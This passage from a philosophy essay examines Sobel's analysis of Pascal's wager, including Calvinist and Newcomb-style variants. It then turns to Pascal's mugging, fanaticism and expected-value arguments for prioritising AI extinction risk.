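The wager can still favour belief even if God might reject people who cultivate it for the reward. Suppose someone gives God's existence a 10% probability and thinks there is a 70% chance that God, if he exists, would reject such people. Cultivating belief is still worth 0.03ω. If God saves no doubters, doubt is worth nothing, so belief has the higher expected value. Doubt has the higher expected value only if God would save honest doubters in enough of the cases where he would reject those who cultivated belief. If he would save them in all of those cases, doubt would be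 worth 0.07ω.

### When belief has an infinite cost

Some people regard reason itself as something great, and Sobel includes a wager in which giving it up makes the cost of belief infinite. Suppose such a person puts God's existence at 1%, values salvation at ω and values the loss of reason at −ω. Believing is then worth

0.01ω − ω = −0.99ω

and the person should not believe. With ∞ the same calculation gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The person pays the cost for certain and has only a small chance of the reward, so belief wins only if the reward is large enough relative to the cost. If losing one's reason were a tenth as bad as salvation is good, God's existence would have to be more than 10% likely. If salvation were worth ω², a probability of 1% would be plenty.

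This wager assigns a number to the complaint that it is irrational, or even immoral, to believe something for the sake of a reward. Jackson and Rogers similarly suggest subtracting a penalty for breaking the rule against such beliefs. But a finite penalty makes no difference beside 0.01ω, so the complaint has to be that the penalty is infinite. Few people seem to value their reason that highly. Someone who would gladly believe an overoptimistic prognosis if it helped them recover from an illness would trade some of their reason for a finite good.

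### Belief as a sign of salvation

In the wagers so far, a person's actions can help bring about their salvation. John Calvin taught that God has already decided whom to save and that nothing people do can change this. An appendix to Sobel's 1996 article compares Newcomb's problem with a similar problem that Sobel thought Calvin's ideas suggested.

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever is in the closed box, you get $1,000 more by taking both. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with the million. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the outcomes they indicate are, which supports taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory, which Sobel favored,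 ranks acts only by their effects, which supports taking both.

Crooked Timber's *Max Weber's Newcomb problem* (2012) finds the same structure in the sociologist Max Weber's account of Calvinists. Calvinists believe that hard-working and thrifty people are more likely to be among the elect, the people God has chosen to save, though hard work does not cause God to choose anyone. According to Philosophy Now's *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin*, a perfectly Christian life is the only hint that someone is among the elect.

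Suppose that 20% of believers and 1% of unbelievers are among the elect, and that belief has a cost of 10:

| | Elect | Not elect |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | ω − 10 | −10 |
| Do not believe | ω | 0 |

Not believing is better by 10 in both columns, so it dominates. The evidential theory still favors belief, which it values at 0.2ω − 10, against 0.01ω for unbelief. The causal theory uses the same probability of election, *c*, for both options, because believing does not affect it. The values are then *c*ω − 10 and *c*ω, and unbelief wins by 10. (With ∞ the causal calculation would give a tie.)

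The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the usual calculation assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the person does. For the Calvinist, belief does not cause election but is still evidence of it. On a causal theory like Sobel's, the Calvinist has no reason to take up a burdensome belief for the sake of salvation. Someone who enjoys the religious life may still have a good reason to live it.

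A related idea is that a rational choice should be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best when you suppose you have made it. Hájek credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey and Sobel. Taking only the closed box is not ratifiable, because if you suppose you have chosen it, the million is very probably inside and you would do better by taking both boxes. Taking both is ratifiable, because if you suppose you have chosen that, the closed box is probably empty and you would lose $1,000 by leaving the open one.

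Calvinist belief also fails the test. If you suppose you have chosen to believe, you are more likely to be among the elect, but you would be just as likely to be saved without giving up the 10. In an ordinary Pascalian wager, deciding to believe usually passes, because you would lose the chance of a reward if you stopped believing.

Jeffrey, in *Decision*, describes Newcomb problems as cases in which you see your acts as mere symptoms of conditions you would like to promote or prevent. This suggests a way to reconcile the two theories. A Calvinist who notices in herself a strong wish to believe already has the good news, and she may learn nothing more by acting on the wish. If so, she should avoid the burden of belief on the evidential theory too. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, finds it plausible that such self-knowledge would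 remove the disagreement for ideal reasoners. He argues, however, that the two theories would still lead them to different choices in some Newcomb problems where no option dominates. The Calvinist table is not one of these, because unbelief dominates in it.

### Theists, atheists and would-be theists

Oppy takes Sobel's verdict to be that different wagers should persuade different reasonable theists, and that none should persuade reasonable atheists.

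The second half does not follow from Sobel's rule of maximizing expected value. An atheist who is certain that God does not exist but would be happier as a believer has a practical reason to cultivate belief. An atheist who gives A a probability of 2% and C a probability of 1%, and values salvation at ω, should also try to believe in A.

Some atheists can consistently reject all the wagers. They may expect a religious life to make them worse off, and either think a god like C at least as probable as any god who rewards believers or place an infinite value on reason. Showing that only these atheists are reasonable would require a further argument about which probabilities and values are reasonable. The first half of the verdict has exceptions too. A theist who is sure that God saves everyone, and who finds religious life a burden, gets no practical reason to believe from any of these wagers.

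The summary of Theodore Drange's 2006 review that Augustine lists credits Sobel with "demolishing all of the main arguments for God's existence" and mentions the practical reasons for belief without saying whether any succeed. Drange had published his own critique, *Pascal's Wager Refuted*, in 2000. Craig calls Sobel's treatment of the wagers "sympathetic". The two readings are compatible, because a wager can give someone a reason to believe in God without being an argument that God exists.

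Craig's reading fits less well with Oppy's. Craig describes the wagers as ones that a "would-be theist" might face, and a would-be theist does not yet believe. Sobel's opening question is also about someone undecided, and Oppy's division into theists and atheists leaves out such a person.

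## Pascal's mugging, fanaticism and AI risk

Elsewhere in *Logic and Theism*, Sobel is more suspicious of infinite expected value. In a note on whether there could be a best possible world, he discusses the St Petersburg game, a puzzle from the early eighteenth century. You toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and if the first tails comes on toss *n*, you win 2ⁿ dollars. You have a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Hájek and Jackson remark that most people would not pay more than $20 to play.

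Oppy reports Sobel's view that the infinite expected value is, at first sight, irrelevant to what someone should pay, because the player knows she will get back a finite sum. Oppy points out that the coin might never land tails, in which case the player would get nothing back. She therefore knows only that any return will be finite, but Oppy thinks this is enough for Sobel's point.

Finite prizes can't be the whole problem, though, because every ordinary gamble also pays a finite sum. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, whatever you win, handing it back for another play would raise your expected value, so the game is better than every one of its possible results. The game's infinite expected value also depends on prizes nobody could pay. If the bank stops the game after 40 tosses, when the top prize is about a trillion dollars,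 the expected value is $40.

In Pascal's wager the prize is infinite, while in the St Petersburg game only the expected value is. Pascal's mugging raises the same problem even though both the prize and the expected value are finite.

### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. Even 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. You would give the threat a tiny probability, but one still greater than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

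Yudkowsky had in mind a reasoner that gives a hypothesis a higher probability the shorter the computer program needed to specify it. A short program can specify an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He worried that an AI built to reason this way would let improbable threats with enormous stakes override everything else, and he had no solution that satisfied him.

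The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the case as a dialogue with smaller numbers and a reward in place of the threat. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. An unarmed mugger, who claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain, in happy days, is

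(1/10¹⁶) × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal values each extra day as much as the last and is not averse to risk. He says he has doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

The general view behind the mugging is *fanaticism*. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as follows: for any finite good *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that having *y* with probability *p* is better than having *x* for sure. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on how valuable things can get is a fanatic in this sense, since *y* only has to be worth more than *x*/*p*. (Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness.)

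A fanatic can still turn down a particular offer. If Bostrom's Pascal had put the mugger's chances a thousand times lower, the promised days would have been worth only a tenth of a day to him, and he would have kept his wallet. Someone who prefers any chance of an infinite prize to every finite good would accept such a prize however small the chance. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic is under pressure to share this preference. The fanatic already prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast finite reward to a sure good. An infinite reward at the same odds is at least as good, so the fanatic should prefer that to the sure good too. Anyone who accepts fanaticism is therefore committed to the preferences that Pascal's wager needs, at least for ordinary positive probabilities.

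### What carries over from Sobel

Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging three years after Sobel's book came out, so Sobel did not apply his analysis to it himself. Applying it to the mugging is a comparison of the arguments' structure.

Sobel's hyperreal numbers don't help with the mugging. He used them because, with ∞, wagering for God and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager have the same expected value. The mugging produces no such tie. Giving up the wallet has an expected value of 99 days, tossing a coin about it has 49.5, and keeping it has zero. People object to this ranking because it seems wrong.

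The objection from rival hypotheses carries over better to the mugging. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and model their answer on the many-gods objection. Another visitor from the Seventh Dimension might reward Pascal for *refusing* to pay, a remote possibility that the mugger leaves out. Hiller and Hasan think that Pascal's evidence gives him no reason to expect more from the remote possibilities that favour paying than from those that favour refusing, so he can ignore both.

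Yudkowsky had considered this answer and doubted that it would work with finite stakes. Infinite rewards all look the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel, but finite ones have to cancel almost exactly. Using Bostrom's numbers, suppose Pascal thinks a reward for refusing is as large as the reward for paying and 90% as likely. Paying is still better by 9 days on average. He should keep his wallet only if the two chances are within 1% of each other, and a bigger promise would require a closer match.

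Hiller and Hasan have a further argument that helps to fill this gap. A being who could give out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. That seems right about street muggers, but it won't settle every case, because sometimes the evidence does favor one side.

Another reply is that bigger promises are less believable. In the same dialogue, Pascal proposes that the chance of receiving *x* days is 1/(10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)). The promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day, however large *x* is. The mugger answers by inventing a boss with a crowd of helpers who are all silently making the same promise, so Pascal needs a steeper formula. He eventually admits that he is picking formulas to get the answer he wants. This is a mistake under Sobel's distinction between practical and intellectual reasons, because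 an unwelcome conclusion about what to do is not evidence that the mugger is lying.

Sobel's claim that the answer depends on a person's values also applies to Pascal's mugging. Bostrom's Pascal has to pay the mugger because he sets no upper limit on the value of happy days, and someone for whom extra days eventually stop mattering much would not have to. Recent writers go further than Sobel and ask which of these ways of valuing things is defensible.

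### Accepting fanaticism or avoiding it

Beckstead and Thomas start with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹, and will almost certainly die that night.

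There are only three ways to respond. One can accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism. One can hold that some swap along the way was not an improvement, however large the finite increase in the reward. Or one can deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the start, which few people want to do.

The usual way to reject a swap is to put an upper limit on value, but this has a drawback even in ordinary gambles such as coin tosses. Suppose the value of 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already very close to the limit. One coin toss gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who accepts the limit should choose the first, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years.

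A limit also makes the value of saving people here depend on distant events. If enough good things have happened in other galaxies, the world is already near the limit, and saving people here adds almost nothing. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) makes the same objection using ancient Egypt, whose people's lives should have no bearing on which charity to support today. Wilkinson adds that anyone who avoids fanaticism must decline attractive trade-offs, and must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible view.

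Russell is not persuaded by the complaint about distant galaxies, which relies on *separability*, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when you add the same unaffected lives elsewhere to both. He argues that this principle conflicts with fanaticism. His proof uses the St Petersburg game. Let lottery W create 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one fewer life, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

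But one can link the lotteries with an extra coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. Each still has the right probabilities, and together X and Y always create twice as many lives as W, just as two copies of W do. So the two copies of W would have to be better than a pair of lotteries that always creates the same number of lives. Russell concludes that separability is false or that the number of happy lives is not all that matters. He allows that a restricted version of separability might still support fanaticism, and he does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

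The remaining strategy is to ignore tiny probabilities. Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. It matches how most people would respond to Pascal's mugger, but it is hard to state properly. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an even chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless more specific futures, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold, and that ignoring them all would be absurd.

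They suggest ignoring the extreme ends of the range of results instead. The ranking still changes abruptly at the threshold, so a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The proposal also still favours some long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, any sure good is still worse than a 0.000011 probability of some large enough good.

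More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues for fanaticism from uncertainty about which view of risk is correct. As Beckstead and Thomas had already described, if you weigh moral theories by expected value, even a small credence in a fanatical theory will make your choices fanatical, because so much more is at stake under that theory. I think this argument is weak against committed opponents of fanaticism, who reject expected value for weighing gambles and so have no reason to use it for weighing theories. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) examines the arguments for and against fanaticism in morally motivated choices, and considers averting huge losses as well as securing huge gains.

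It is fairly plausible that extra years of one's own life eventually add little, and a person who thinks so can turn down both the devil and the mugger. But the case for giving AI risk priority usually concerns lives saved, and it is much harder to believe that the ten-billionth life saved matters less than the first.

### The case for giving AI risk priority

Sobel's wagers concern belief in God, but later writers applied Pascal's reasoning to AI. Some kept the infinite stakes. Hájek and Jackson cite Derek Leben, who argued in 2020 that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because there is a chance of an infinite loss. Sobel's tools apply directly to this kind of argument. If AI might cause an infinite loss, it might also prevent one, for example by stopping some other catastrophe, so we have to compare the probabilities and the sizes of the losses.

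Most of the arguments use finite numbers. In 2013 Bostrom argued that, since humanity could last another billion years on Earth, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point could be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. This follows if about 10¹⁶ people could live in that time, because 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ is 100 million. An earlier calculation of his, which Russell discusses, includes people living throughout our supercluster of galaxies. On that calculation, lowering the risk by one in 10²⁴ is better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Russell finds this troubling, since sacrificing those 100,000 lives would almost certainly achieve nothing.

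In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) has the mugger argue from the billion-year estimate of the Earth's habitable lifetime and about ten quadrillion future people, instead of claiming magical powers. As Hiller and Hasan describe the argument, expected value theory then requires people to base even their smallest decisions on the long-term future, and Balfour's mugger suggests that this may be a reason to give up the theory.

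These calculations concern changes in risk, which can be tiny even when the risk itself is large. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These are judgments, but the researchers would have to be wrong by a factor of many trillions for the danger to be as improbable as the mugger's promise. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe can conclude that governments should take it seriously without accepting fanaticism.

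The chance that one person's effort or donation makes the difference may well be tiny. Suppose a $1 billion program would lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, and that each donation contributes in proportion to its size. A donation of $1,000 then has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is worth eight lives in expectation, not counting future generations. If the program is a thousand times less effective, the figure falls to 0.008, and the donor might do better to buy malaria nets. The case for the donation then rests on future generations and starts to look Pascalian.

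The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on causes where one has a small chance of making a difference to voting in an election, which few people regard as a mugging. Ignoring small chances would also be odd here, because if a million people each ignored the one-in-a-billion effect of giving $1,000, together they would pass up the whole program. Hiller and Hasan similarly think a driver should count a car's emissions, even though one trip is very unlikely to cause harm.

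Hiller and Hasan's test asks whether a possibility is offset by equally likely possibilities on the other side. In the mugger's case it plausibly is. A donation to AI safety might also backfire, for instance if the research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. In the illustration, if the chance of causing extinction were 90% of the chance of averting it, the expected benefit would drop from eight lives to 0.8. People can investigate this risk, unlike the mugger's powers. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of the long-term risks Balfour discusses do cancel out, so they do not accept that expected value requires people to devote their lives to the far future.

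The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different criticism. He accepts expected value but questions how much value is at stake. Suppose humanity faces a 5% risk of extinction in this century and in every later one. It can expect to survive only about 19 more centuries, rather than the ten million in a billion years. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the expected number from 19 to 20. So a high estimate of the danger makes the future less valuable, unless the danger falls sharply after the present period. Those who believe it will fall can still use the enormous numbers, but they need evidence for that belief as well as for the risk itself. The criticism does not affect the part of the argument that counts only people alive today.
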